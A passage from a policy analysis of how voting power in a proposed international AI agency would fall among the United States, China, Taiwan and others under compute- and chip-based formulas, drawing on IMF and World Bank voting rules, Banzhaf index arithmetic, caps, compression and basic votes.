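Whether Taiwan could control the agency alone is the closest call. *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from the supply-chain data vendor WireScreen, puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge AI chip fabrication at about 90%, apparently because it counts all of TSMC's output as Taiwan's. That share would give Taiwan sole control, but a vendor's rounded figure is weak evidence for that conclusion.

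Negotiators could avoid much of this trouble by choosing a requirement that no member's share is close to. For compute by location, 80% would work for now. China would need more than 20% to block decisions alone, more than it has even in the high smuggling case. The United States would need 80% to pass decisions alone, which is above the top of its range. That gap may not last, since the American share could reach 77% or more by 2028.

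### The IMF's 85% rule

The best-known precedent for requiring a large majority is the IMF. Its Board of Governors usually decides by a simple majority of votes, but IMF (2016) lists eleven kinds of financial decision that need 85% of the total voting power, including changing quotas, selling gold, expelling a member and amending the founding Articles. Nine others need 70%, including suspending a member's voting rights.

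The United States has 16.49% of the votes, according to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*. That is about one and a half points more than it needs to block a decision alone when the threshold is 85%. The next largest member, Japan, has 6.14%. The United States can't block a decision alone when the threshold is 70%. On the arithmetic alone, the other members could suspend its voting rights but could not expel it.

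The veto has held up reforms that nearly all other members wanted. The IMF's members agreed in 2010 to shift votes towards emerging economies, but American law requires Congress to authorise any change in the US quota. The United States, which then held 16.75% of the votes, had still not approved the package in April 2015 (Congressional Research Service, 2015). The other members had at most 83.25%, too few to pass the reforms without it. Congress authorised the change that December. By 21 January 2016, 149 members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted the related amendment, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017).

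The same thing has happened since with a quota review that the IMF approved in 2023. It had still not taken effect in April 2026, when the managing director said she was optimistic that Congress would approve it, according to *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In October 2026 the United States still had roughly 16% of the votes and its veto, according to GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions*.

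A state with a veto can also use it to block changes to the formula that gives it the veto. Changing the IMF's quota formula needs 85% of the vote, as Boston University (2025) notes, so the United States can block a change, and so can the European members together. Boston University calculates that fully realigning quotas to the existing formula would cut the American share to 13.99%, too little for a veto. In practice the IMF applies the formula only to newly created quotas, so old shares persist. An AI agency that needed 85% of the vote to update its chip figures would have the same problem on a larger scale, because compute shares change as much in a year as IMF shares do in decades.

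At the World Bank, whether the United States can block an amendment alone depends on the required majority as well as its vote share. The bank consists of several organisations with separate votes, and World Bank's *United States* gives the American share in each. The United States has 16.05% in the main lending arm and 16.96% in the arm that lends to private companies. Amendments in both need 85%, so it can veto them. In the fund for the poorest countries, amendments need 80% and the United States has 9.56%, less than half of what it would need to block them alone.

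The IMF's 85% requirement lets its largest member, with 16% of the votes, block decisions that all the other members support. In an AI agency that counted compute by location, the largest member would have 72% of the votes and could block decisions under any requirement above 28%. An 85% requirement there would protect the other members, because the largest member would need some of their votes to pass a decision.

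### Voting power and the Banzhaf index

A veto table leaves out the states that often tip a decision without being able to block one alone. China at 10% is the obvious case. The Banzhaf index captures this kind of influence by counting the winning groups in which a state is critical, meaning that they would lose without its vote. As a share of all voting power:

index of a state = groups in which that state is critical ÷ the sum of this count over all states

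To keep the counting manageable, let the United States have 72%, China 10% and nine other states 2% each. The eleven states can form 2,048 groups, counting the empty one. At 85%:

1. Every group that can pass a decision includes the United States, because the others have only 28%.
2. With China on board, the United States needs 3 more points, so it needs two of the nine small states. There are 502 groups that have at least two.
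3. Without China it needs 13 points, so it needs seven small states. There are 46 groups of that kind.
4. The United States is critical in all 548 of these winning groups.
5. China is critical where the group has between two and six small states, which happens in 456 groups.
6. Each small state is critical in 8 groups with China and 28 groups without it, or 36.

The counts add up to 548 + 456 + 9 × 36 = 1,328. Dividing each count by that total gives the United States about 41% of the voting power, China 34% and each of the nine small states 2.7%.

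| Majority requirement | United States | China | Each small state | Groups that can pass a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1,024 (50%) |
| 75% | 92.5% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1,014 (49.5%) |
| 85% | 41.3% | 34.3% | 2.7% | 548 (26.8%) |

*Sourced: the vote shares of the United States and China. Assumed: nine other states with 2% each. Calculated: the voting power and the groups.*

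If decisions require two thirds of the vote, the United States has all the voting power, and the other ten states' votes can never change a result. Luxembourg's votes had the same problem in the 1950s, in the council of what is now the EU. At a 75% threshold, China has five times as many votes as a small state but hardly any more influence, because any two small states can replace it. Its influence jumps only when the threshold is too high for small states to replace it easily. Raising the threshold from 75% to 85% would therefore matter far more to China than gaining a few points of vote share.

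The index can also produce counterintuitive results. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* calculates it for all 191 IMF members. At a 50% requirement, the United States has 23.26% of the voting power, well above its share of the votes. At 85%, it has 2.91%, the same as Japan, China and Germany, although it is the only one of the four that can veto a decision alone. This happens because few groups reach 85%, and nearly all of those only just reach it. Almost any of them would fall below 85% without Germany, just as they would without the United States. The index measures how often a state is critical in a winning group, not whether it can block everyone else.

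A state's votes and its voting power can move in opposite directions. The same paper cites a study of an earlier IMF reform in which 38 countries lost votes but gained Banzhaf power. A state that lost votes when an AI agency updated its chip figures might also gain voting power, so governments would have to calculate the effect on their voting power before deciding whether to object.

#### Alliances

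The index assumes that all coalitions are equally likely, which means that each state is equally likely to vote for or against a proposal, regardless of how the others vote. Under this assumption, the United States agrees with China half the time, as often as it agrees with Japan. The assumption is false because allies are more likely to vote together.

If six of the nine small states in the example always vote with the United States, the bloc has 84% of the vote and needs any one of the four other states to reach the 85% threshold. China's share of the voting power then falls from 34% to 5%, the same as that of each unaligned small state. If a seventh small state joins, the bloc has 86% and can pass decisions alone, so China has no influence. If instead China opposes every American proposal and the small states vote independently, any three small states can block a proposal.

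Researchers have tried to account for alliances when measuring voting power. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* reviews work by Aleskerov and colleagues on the IMF's Executive Board, where small members share a director. They gave more weight to coalitions of countries with regional or political ties. With an 85% requirement, the group led by the Netherlands then had more power than the United States, contrary to the classical indices. In a later version, which used trade between countries to estimate their willingness to cooperate, these preferences mattered more at higher requirements, where an AI agency would most want a reliable measure. The effect was especially strong for smaller countries.

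The equal-likelihood assumption is reasonable for drafting a founding treaty because it ignores current politics. The treaty may last for decades, and a rule that looks fair only because of today's friendships between states could look very different after a change of government. Ignoring politics also makes the assumption a poor way to predict next year's votes.

On the central estimates for compute by location, a group of likely partners made up of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom and the whole EU would have 80.5% of the vote. Adding all of the "all others" row, which includes Canada, Norway and Australia, brings the group to 84%. It could then pass decisions at a 75% threshold, but at 85% it would be one point short and would need one of India, Malaysia, Singapore or the UAE, each of which has at least 1%. Saudi Arabia's 0.5% would not be enough. The estimates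 for small countries are too rough to rely on a one-point gap, but these four countries would have far more bargaining power than the index gives a typical 2% state.

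## Blended formulas, basic votes, caps and compression

Negotiators who find a 72% vote share for the United States too high can keep compute in the formula but mix it with other measures, shrink large shares, give every state some equal votes, cap the largest share, or count states as well as votes. Under either the IMF's method of shrinking shares or its system of equal votes, the United States could still pass decisions alone if they required two-thirds of the votes. The stronger adjustments would prevent this, but some would give Taiwan or China a veto.

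### Blending three measures

A blend is a weighted average of a state's shares under several formulas:

vote share = *a* × share of compute + *b* × share of fabrication + *c* × share of investment

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. The table uses compute by location, leading-edge fabrication and private investment, first with equal weights and then with fabrication counted double (a quarter, a half and a quarter).

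| Country or group | Equal thirds | Fabrication counted double |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.3% | 42.7% |
| China | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| Taiwan | 28.7% | 42.8% |
| South Korea | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Japan | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Netherlands | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Rest of the EU | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Malaysia | 0.5% | 0.4% |
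| Singapore | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| India | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| All others | 2.6% | 1.9% |

*Calculated: all figures, from the central estimates in the earlier share tables. Assumed: the weights, and every figure labelled as assumed in those tables. Sourced: nothing directly. Columns may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.*

If compute, chip-making and investment each count for a third and decisions require two-thirds of the vote, the United States has a sole veto but needs 12.4 more points to pass anything, which Taiwan could supply. Taiwan and China could also block a decision together, but their combined 33.6% is only a fraction of a point more than they need, and their governments rarely agree. If decisions require 85%, the United States and Taiwan each have a sole veto. Together they hold 83%, and either South Korea or China could supply the last two points.

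If fabrication counts double, the United States and Taiwan are nearly tied, and each can block any decision alone under both voting requirements. Together they have 85.5% of the vote, enough to pass any decision. South Korea's share rises from 2.2% to 2.9%, but its votes can no longer change any result.

One argument for the extra weight is that compute and investment overlap. Investors' money pays for chips in American data centres, so a formula with equal thirds credits the United States twice for some of the same activity. Boston University makes a similar complaint about the IMF's formula, whose trade variable double-counts cross-border flows in a way that favours rich countries.

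The definition of fabrication matters as much as its weight. 2023 figures in Semiconductor Digest give Taiwan 68% of world capacity at 16/14 nm and below, which would cut its share of the equal-thirds blend to 23%. OECD data covering all capacity below 20 nm would cut that share to about 15.4%, barely enough to veto decisions that require an 85% majority.

New American factories would raise the United States' blended share only slowly. If the country reached the 28% of advanced capacity that SemiMedia reports as a forecast for 2030, its blended share would rise to 61%. It would need about 45% of advanced capacity to reach the two thirds required to pass decisions alone, assuming its other two shares stayed the same.

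### The IMF quota formula

The best-known working blend is the one that guides IMF quotas. The IMF's *Quota Formula Review* sets it out:

calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is a member's percentage of the world total, and the IMF rescales the results to add up to 100%. Forethought gives the definitions:

- GDP is 60% GDP at market exchange rates and 40% GDP at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices.
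- Openness is the sum of a country's yearly payments and receipts for goods, services, income and transfers.
- Variability is the standard deviation of current receipts and net capital flows, so it measures how much a country's foreign income fluctuates.
- Reserves are twelve-month averages of foreign currency and gold holdings.

An AI agency could replace these variables with compute, fabrication and investment, but copying the IMF's timetable would be a mistake. In September 2025, the IMF extended its quota data only to 2023, which had ended about 20 months earlier (IMF, 2025). If the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.6× a year, figures that old would miss about four fifths of it.

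According to the IMF, a member's quota sets the maximum amount of money it must provide, and a new member pays its subscription in full on joining. A government that exaggerated its economy to gain votes would therefore have to pay more, whereas one that exaggerated its stock of chips would pay nothing extra unless the AI agency based its fees on the same figures.

### Compression and square-root weights

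The exponent of 0.95 is the compression factor. Raising every share to a power below 1 and rescaling takes votes from large members and gives them to small ones:

new share of a state = (old share)^*k* ÷ sum of (old share)^*k* over all states

In the earlier example, the United States has 72%, China 10% and nine other states 2% each. With *k* = 0.95, the 72 becomes 58.1, the 10 becomes 8.9 and each 2 becomes 1.93. The eleven results add up to 84.4, so the United States has 58.1 ÷ 84.4, or 68.9%.

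| Power *k* | United States | China | Each small state | Can the US pass decisions alone at two thirds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no compression) | 72% | 10% | 2% | yes |
| 0.95 | 68.9% | 10.6% | 2.3% | yes |
| 0.925 | 67.2% | 10.8% | 2.4% | yes |
| 0.9 | 65.5% | 11.1% | 2.6% | no |
| 0.5 (square root) | 34.8% | 13.0% | 5.8% | no |

*Sourced: the American and Chinese shares without compression. Assumed: nine other states with 2% each. Calculated: everything else.*

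IMF staff have simulated compression factors of 0.925 and 0.975, and neither would end American control in this example. When decisions need an 85% majority, the IMF's usual factor of 0.95 makes blocking slightly easier, since China would need two small states to join it instead of three.

Taking square roots changes the results much more. The United States could no longer pass any decision alone, and it would keep its veto under a two-thirds threshold by only 1.5 points. Under an 85% threshold, China could block a decision with any one small state, and any three small states could block one without China.

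The result depends heavily on the number of members. If 98 states instead of nine shared the last 18% equally, taking square roots would cut the American share to 15.8%. That is too little to veto decisions that need a two-thirds majority and barely enough to veto those that need 85%. With the 0.95 factor, the United States would still have 67.1%.

Compression also gives states more combined weight if they stay separate. If the EU had 4% of the world's compute, its square-root weight would be 2 as one member, but a combined 10.4 as 27 members with equal amounts of compute. Applying square roots to a row such as "rest of the EU" therefore requires figures for each country in it.

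In 1946, the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed weighting votes in a world assembly by the square root of each country's population, so that citizens of large and small countries would have the same chance of influencing a decision. That argument doesn't apply to chips, so an agency would need another reason to choose the square root over, say, a power of 0.7.

### Basic votes

If basic votes, which every member gets in equal number, make up a fraction *b* of all votes and the agency has *n* members, then:

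new share = (1 − *b*) × old share + *b* ÷ *n*

If 5.5% of the votes were shared equally among 100 members, the United States would have 0.945 × 72% + 0.055%, or 68.1%. It could still pass decisions alone if they required two thirds of the votes, and block them alone if they required 85%. China would have 9.5% and would need 5.5 points from other states to block a decision requiring 85%, up from 5.

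Basic votes raise the share only of states that start below the average. With 100 members the average is 1%, so a state with 2% of the compute would drop to 1.95%, while a state with no AI chips would get 0.055%. Basic votes of this size would help the poorest members a little, at the expense of countries like the UAE and India as well as the United States.

The 5.5% follows current practice. The treaty text in the Irish Statute Book sets the IMF's basic votes at 5.502% of the total, which gives each of its 191 members about 0.03%. The World Bank's *Allocation of Votes by Organization* puts basic votes at 5.55% for both its main lending arm and the arm that lends to private companies.

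The percentage replaced a fixed number, which the Parliament of Australia gives as 250 basic votes for each IMF member. A fixed number becomes a smaller share of the total as the other votes multiply, and in an AI agency this would happen very fast. If basic votes started at 5.5% of the total and capacity votes grew 2.6× a year with the stock of chips, the basic votes' share would fall to 2.2% after one year and 0.9% after two.

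Basic votes would have to exceed about 7.5% of the total to end American control of decisions that need a two-thirds majority, and about 80% to end the American veto over decisions that need 85%. According to Forethought, the World Bank's investment insurance agency adds enough votes to give developed and developing countries equal totals, rather than a small fixed percentage. An AI agency could similarly give half the votes to the United States and China and half to everyone else. If each half were divided in proportion to compute, the United States would have about 44% of the votes and China 6%.

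### Caps

A cap limits any state's share and passes the excess to the other members. If the agency redistributes the excess in proportion to existing shares, then:

new share of an uncapped state = old share × (100% − cap) ÷ (100% − capped state's old share)

A 30% cap cuts the United States' share from 72% to 30% and multiplies every other share by 2.5. China rises from 10% to 25%, Japan and India from 1.5% to 3.75% each, and the EU from 4% to 10%.

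With the cap, no state can block a decision alone if passing it takes a two-thirds majority, although the United States could do so with only Japan's help. If passing it takes 85%, the United States and China can each block it alone. China couldn't do this before the cap, so negotiators who wanted to limit the United States would have given China a veto. Any cap below 58% has this effect if the agency redistributes the excess votes in proportion.

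China stays below the 30% cap on the central estimate. It would reach the cap if its share of compute were above 12%, which is within the 8% to 15% range. In the high smuggling case, its 14.7% share of compute would give it 36.8% of the votes, so the agency would have to cap China too and redistribute China's excess votes. Both countries would then have 30% each, and all other countries together would have 40%.

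Dividing the American excess equally would avoid a Chinese veto. With 100 members, each of the other 99 would get 0.42 points, so China would have only 10.4%. The treaty would have to prescribe redistribution in either case, because if the agency discarded the excess and counted only the remaining 58 points, the American 30 points would be worth 51.7% of the votes.

Forethought reports that Intelsat's early agreements limited new members' shares so that the United States was guaranteed at least 50.5%. The permanent agreements of 1973 instead capped the American share at 40%, however much the country used the satellites. In an AI agency based on compute, a 40% cap would mean the United States could still block decisions alone under both voting requirements. It would also give China 21.4%, enough to block decisions alone under the 85% requirement.

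Caps also magnify errors in small figures. Under the leading-edge fabrication formula, capping Taiwan at 30% and redistributing its excess would push the United States over the cap too. After a second redistribution, South Korea's share would rise from 5% to 28.6%, enough to block alone any decision that requires an 85% majority. The original 5% was partly a guess, and the cap would multiply any error in it almost sixfold.

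### Counting states as well as votes

With a second count, a decision needs the support of a certain number of states as well as a share of the votes. If an agency with 100 members required the support of more than half of them, any 50 could block a decision, even if none of them had any AI chips. The United States would keep its veto over decisions that need two thirds or 85% of the votes, but it would need the support of 50 other states to pass anything.

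The IMF counts members as well as votes for its most serious decisions. An amendment needs three fifths of the members and 85% of the votes, so any 77 of the 191 members can block one, however few votes they have. Expelling a member takes a majority of the governors and 85% of the votes.

In the eleven-state example, a decision would need the support of six states. With a two-thirds vote threshold, this rule would reduce the American share of voting power on the Banzhaf index from 100% to 34%. Each of the other ten states would have 6.6%, so China would have no more influence than a state with a fifth of its votes. With an 85% threshold, China's share would fall from 34% to 22%, while each small state's would double to 5.5%.

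A count of member states can also override a veto if the treaty makes it an alternative to the weighted vote. Forethought reports that Intelsat's assembly could pass a decision with either two thirds of the states and two thirds of the investment, or 85% of the states regardless of investment. Most laws in the Council of the EU need support from 55% of its members, representing 65% of the population, but a proposal that falls short on population still passes unless at least four members oppose it. Under a similar rule, the United States would need three allies to block a decision in an AI agency, even with 72% of the votes.

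### Which adjustments change the outcome

| Adjustment | United States | China | At two thirds | At 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 10% | US control | US veto |
| Blend, equal thirds | 54.3% | 4.9% | US veto | US and Taiwan vetoes |
| Blend, fabrication doubled | 42.7% | 3.9% | US and Taiwan vetoes | US and Taiwan vetoes |
| Compression, 0.95 | 68.9% | 10.6% | US control | US veto |
| Compression, square root | 34.8% | 13.0% | US veto | US veto |
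| Basic votes, 5.5% | 68.1% | 9.5% | US control | US veto |
| Compression of 0.95 and basic votes | 63.5% | 9.8% | US veto | US veto |
| 30% cap, excess in proportion | 30% | 25% | no vetoes | US and Chinese vetoes |
| 30% cap, excess shared equally | 30% | 10.4% | no vetoes | US veto |
| Majority of states as well | 72% | 10% | US veto; any 50 states can block | US veto; any 50 states can block |

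*Sourced: the unadjusted shares. Assumed: all weights, powers and caps; eleven members in the two rows with compression alone; and 100 members wherever the number matters in other rows, with equal compute for the 98 smaller states in the combined row. Calculated: everything else. "Control" and "veto" mean sole control and sole veto.*

The IMF's 0.95 factor and basic votes, which look like concessions to small states, would together cut the United States' share to 63.5%, below the two thirds it would need to pass decisions alone. Either adjustment by itself would leave it above that threshold. If compute kept growing at recent rates for a year, the American share of compute would rise to 75.7% and China's would fall to 6.3%. The same two adjustments would then leave the United States with about 66.8% of the vote, just enough to pass decisions alone again.

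## How membership changes the shares

If the United States stayed out of an agency that based votes on the location of AI chips, China's share would rise from 10% to about 36%, enough to block any decision that needs two thirds of the vote. China wouldn't need to add a single chip. An agency divides the votes among its members only, so when a state stays out, every member's share grows in the same proportion:

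new share of a member = old share ÷ (100% − combined old share of the absent states)

Without the United States the divisor is 28%, and 10% ÷ 28% is 35.7%.

The United States could block every decision by joining and never voting, because its 72% share would still count in the total. It would lose that power by staying out, but the agency's members would then host only about a quarter of the world's AI compute.

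### An agency without the United States or China

| Formula | Without the United States | Without China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute by location | China 35.7%: sole veto at two thirds and above | US 80%: sole control up to 75% |
| Compute by owner | China 42.5%: sole veto at two thirds and above | US 87.4%: sole control up to 85% |
| All wafers | China 35.2%: sole veto at two thirds and above | Taiwan 25%, South Korea 22.8%, Japan 19.9%: sole vetoes at 85% |
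| Equipment | Netherlands 50%: sole control at 50%; Japan 42.9%: sole veto at two thirds and above | US 45.8%: sole veto at two thirds and above |
| Value added | South Korea, Japan, China and Taiwan, 18–19% each: sole vetoes at 85% | US 42.7%: sole veto at two thirds and above |
| Private investment | China 21.1%: sole veto at 85% | US 86%: sole control up to 85% |
| Private investment with Chinese state spending | China 59.8%: sole control at 50% | US 86.1%: sole control up to 85% |
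| Venture capital by investor | UK 20.5%, China 18.2%: sole vetoes at 85% | US 60.9%: sole control at 50% |

*Calculated: all entries, from the central figures in the share tables. Assumed: every other state joins, and the figures labelled as assumed in those tables hold. Sourced: nothing directly. The table leaves out leading-edge logic and accelerator components, where neither absence changes much.*

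Leaving out the United States also multiplies every error in the other states' shares by 3.6. China needs more than 9.33% of the world's compute to block a two-thirds vote, and Banyan Hill puts its share at "less than 10%", which could be above or below that threshold. If Epoch AI's high estimate of chip smuggling is right, China has 14.7% of the world's compute and would have 52.5% of the votes, a majority. Epoch AI's older cluster count, which puts the United States at 75% of compute and China at 15%, would give China 60% of the votes.

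In an agency without the United States, China might soon lose its veto over decisions that need a two-thirds majority. After another year of growth at recent rates, the United States would have 75.7% of the world's compute and China 6.3%. China would then have 26% of the votes, too few to block a decision at two thirds and only just enough at 75%.

If China is absent, the smaller members lose their most useful partner. To block an American proposal at the 85% threshold, they would need more than 13.5 of the remaining 18 points. If China were a member and supported them, they would need just over 5 points besides China's.

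Even a small boycott could help the state it was aimed at. If the EU refused to join because the United States had too many votes, the American share would rise from 72% to exactly 75%, enough to pass decisions alone under a 75% requirement.

### Three ways to treat Taiwan

Most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, and China claims it as part of its territory. International bodies treat Taiwan differently. Article XII of the World Trade Organization's founding agreement lets any "separate customs territory" with full autonomy over its external trade join, and Taiwan did so in 2002, with the same vote as any other member. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) calls its members "economies" and has included Taiwan, as "Chinese Taipei", since 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency stopped treating Taiwan as a member in 1971, after the UN gave China's seat to the People's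 Republic. Its inspectors still monitor Taiwan's nuclear material, under an agreement that also involves the United States.

An AI agency could follow the WTO and give Taiwan its own votes, or follow the International Atomic Energy Agency and inspect Taiwan's factories without giving Taiwan any votes. It could also count those factories toward China's share, which would fit China's legal claim, although the Chinese government doesn't control them. The choice matters most for leading-edge logic chips, where Taiwan has an 85% share by factory site.

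| | Taiwan votes | Its capacity is left out | Its capacity counts for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 85% | no votes | no votes |
| United States | 8% | 53.3% | 8% |
| South Korea | 5% | 33.3% | 5% |
| China | 1% | 6.7% | 86% |
| Rest of the EU | 1% | 6.7% | 1% |
| Sole control | Taiwan, all four requirements | US at 50% | China, all four requirements |
| Sole veto | Taiwan, all four requirements | US at all four; South Korea at 75% and 85% | China, all four requirements |

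*Leading-edge logic by factory site. Assumed: the shares in the first column. Calculated: everything else. Sourced: nothing directly. The four requirements are 50%, two thirds, 75% and 85%.*

With Taiwan left out, South Korea has exactly a third of the votes, one vote short of a veto if decisions require two thirds. That figure relies on a rough estimate of 5%, so nobody could know in advance whether South Korea would have a veto. Counting factories by owner also changes which country has the most votes, giving South Korea 50%, the United States 40% and China 10%. If decisions required 50%, South Korea could pass one alone, but the United States and China could together pass the opposite decision.

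Under the all-wafers formula, leaving Taiwan out would raise China's share from 32% to 38.6%, enough for China alone to block decisions that require a two-thirds majority. Counting Taiwan's factories as China's would raise China's share to 49%, or between 46% and 51% given the uncertainty about Chinese capacity.

Without Taiwan, South Korea would gain the most under the formula based on accelerator components, with 87% of the votes and sole control at all four requirements. If components are assigned by owner, only memory would remain, because according to Epoch AI, all the logic wafers and advanced packaging in its data come from TSMC. The votes would then split 79% to 21% between South Korea and the United States. The indispensability formula could not assign any votes if no AI chip can be made without Taiwan, because the remaining members would have no output to divide.

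An agency could also exclude Taiwan by accident, through its choice of data. The trade dataset BACI has no row for Taiwan and puts its exports under "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified), according to the data site World Trade Atlas. That row had the largest share of world integrated circuit exports in 2024, at 23.9%, ahead of China at 17.6%. A formula based on such data would have to give the largest share of the votes to a statistical category or leave it unassigned.

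MacAskill's proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding members to make China more likely to take part. Forethought's draft treaty then invites "Chinese Taipei" to join later, along with China and the EU. Joining before Taiwan may not allow China to keep it out. Read literally, the draft treats excluding a willing applicant as a major decision, which requires the agreement of states with two thirds of the votes. The United States, with at least 52% of the votes, could always block an exclusion.

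### Three possible voting blocs

States could also try to change the outcome by voting together. The table shows results for three possible blocs: the EU, a larger group of middle powers (the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and India), and two Gulf states (the UAE and Saudi Arabia).

| Formula | EU | Middle powers | UAE and Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by location | 4% | 9% | 2% |
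| Compute by owner | 2.5% | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| All wafers | 6% | **35.5%** (two thirds, 75%, 85%) | 0% |
| Leading-edge logic | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Accelerator components | 0% | **60%** (all four) | 0% |
| Equipment | **28%** (75%, 85%) | **52%** (all four) | 0% |
| Value added | 10.5% | **35%** (two thirds, 75%, 85%) | 0% |
| Indispensability | **21%** (85%) | **58%** (all four) | 0% |
| Private investment | 4% | 7.7% | 0.8% |
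| Private investment with Chinese state spending | 3.5% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| Venture capital by investor | 7% | **at least 16%** (85%) | not published |
| MacAskill's proposal | 6% | 14.6% | under 0.2% |

*Bold marks a blocking minority, with the majority requirements at which the group has one. Every state is a member. Sourced: the EU's 7% of venture capital. Calculated: all other figures, by adding the central shares, including those labelled as assumed in the earlier tables. Assumed: the membership of the middle-power group. For venture capital, the middle-power figure covers only the EU and the United Kingdom.*

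### The EU as one voter

If every state joined the agency, having the EU vote as a single member would not create a new veto under any formula, based on the central estimates. The EU could block decisions under the equipment and indispensability formulas, but the Netherlands could already do so alone under both.

If the United States stays out and decisions require 85% of the vote, the EU would have enough for a veto with 16.9% under the value-added formula, 23.4% under private investment or 15.9% under venture capital by investor. No EU country would have a veto by itself under these formulas. Under compute by location, the EU would have 14.3%, just short of a veto. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* gives older figures of 5% of the world's compute for the EU and 75% for the United States, which would raise the EU's share under that formula to 20%.

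Merging the EU's 27 votes into one doesn't add any capacity. Its main effect is to prevent members from voting differently from one another. The EU could even lose votes if the agency also gave every member basic votes. With 100 members and 5.5% of the total set aside for basic votes, an EU with 4% of compute would have 5.3% of the votes as 27 members but only 3.9% as one. The WTO avoids this loss by giving the EU as many votes as it has member states.

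The larger obstacle is that EU foreign policy decisions usually need unanimity. If the 27 governments disagreed and the EU abstained, its uncast votes would still count in the total. Under the equipment formula with a 75% requirement, an EU abstention would block a decision, so any one of the 27 governments could in effect veto it, as the Netherlands could with its own seat. The Netherlands would also lose the power to vote for a decision that another EU government opposed, so it would have good reason to keep its own seat.

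### A coalition of middle powers

*A Blueprint* calls these countries "bridge powers", meaning countries that have significant AI talent, data and computing infrastructure but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. The memo doesn't list the members, so the group in the table is only one possible reading. Canada would fit too, but most of the tables count it under "all others".

The memo proposes that bridge powers build advanced AI together, pooling their computing power, researchers and data. One expected benefit is negotiating power to help members stop the United States or China from setting the rules alone. In an agency that based votes on chips, the coalition would be too small to do this. Its 9% share by location is below the 15% it would have to exceed under the highest voting requirement, and even the upper ends of its members' ranges add up to exactly 15%, one vote short.

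To block decisions that require 85% of the vote, the group would need additional chips equal to about 7% of the world's stock in October 2026, or roughly 3.3 million H100-equivalents. *A Blueprint* counts on five European "Gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip equalled 2.5 H100s, the five sites would have at least 1.25 million H100-equivalents, which is less than 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2027 if that stock keeps growing 2.6× a year. The timetable also looks doubtful, because Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy reported in June 2026 that construction had not begun, more than a year after the European Commission announced the programme.

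The coalition is much stronger in formulas that count the supply chain. Under value added, none of its members can block a decision alone at any of the four requirements, but together they can block one that needs two thirds of the vote, with 1.7 points to spare. If the agency counts equipment, components or indispensability, they could pass decisions at 50% without the United States or China. Under MacAskill's proposal, the group's 14.6% falls just short of a veto at 85%, and adding Canada's 2.4% would give it one.

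A formula based on researchers might suit the group even better. *A Blueprint* finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But the count includes people who have moved to American companies, so an agency would have to decide whether to count researchers by birthplace or workplace.

Some of the group's strength would come from what its members could withhold. MacAskill suggests that democratic countries form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States, and lists refusing to supply chip-making machines as one threat they could make. But members would also depend on American companies. *A Blueprint* acknowledges that its partnership would need their chips. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the Washington think tank CNAS's index of more than 170 national AI projects, finds that over three fifths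 have a disclosed foreign partner, and that four fifths of those involve an American company.

The members could also join a rival coalition. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want democracies to pool their energy, capital and supply chains with the United States to stay ahead of China. Japan and South Korea, which rely on American military protection, would probably find that easier than voting against Washington. They would also disagree about the formula, because South Korea's share is largest when the formula counts memory chips, and Japan's is largest when it counts equipment and materials.

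If the middle powers instead set up their own agency, the EU would have the kind of power in it that they object to the United States having. If votes were allocated by compute location and the EU voted as one member, it would hold 44%, enough to block decisions alone if they required a two-thirds majority. Japan and India would hold about 17% each and could block decisions alone only if they required 85% of the vote.

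### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

The two Gulf countries have at most 2% of the votes wherever a share is available, and they have no blocking minority. Under the formula based on venture capital by investor, they are grouped with Japan, Canada and many others, and would need more than 15 of the group's 20 percentage points to block a decision. If both the United States and China stayed out of an agency based on compute by location, the two countries would still have only 11%.

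Counting planned data centres makes the two countries look much stronger. In its cluster list, Epoch AI gives a very rough estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents for a 5 GW campus planned for Abu Dhabi in 2030. A separate row lists 2.5 million for part of Stargate UAE, which belongs to the same campus, so adding the two rows counts some of the capacity twice.

At the early 2026 rate of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, the 8.5 GW of announced Gulf projects would hold about 13 million. If they were all running in October 2026, Saudi Arabia and the UAE would together have about 23% of the world's compute, enough to block decisions that require an 85% majority. Epoch AI's estimates for the Abu Dhabi campus and two Saudi projects are higher because they account for the planned completion year. They would give the two countries about 37%, enough to block decisions that require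 a two-thirds majority as well. By the time the projects are finished, growth in other countries' compute would probably reduce the two countries' share to less than 5%.

War could reduce the UAE's share further, since an attack that destroyed chips in a data centre would also remove the votes based on them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that Iran's military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE. They model a long conflict that delays construction by a year, raises building costs by 20% and adds a yearly insurance premium of 1% of capital spending. In that scenario, the UAE falls from first to sixth among the ten countries they compare.

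The two governments also compete for the same developers and depend on American partners. The Emirati company G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus and will operate it with several American companies. Voting against the United States could therefore put at risk the chips on which the Gulf governments' vote shares are based.

If votes were based on government investment in AI, Japan would be a better partner for the UAE than Saudi Arabia would. In CNAS's index, the UAE and Japan account for nearly two thirds of all disclosed sovereign AI investment. Together they could block any decision that required a majority of two thirds or more, and they would fall just short of the votes needed to pass one at two thirds.
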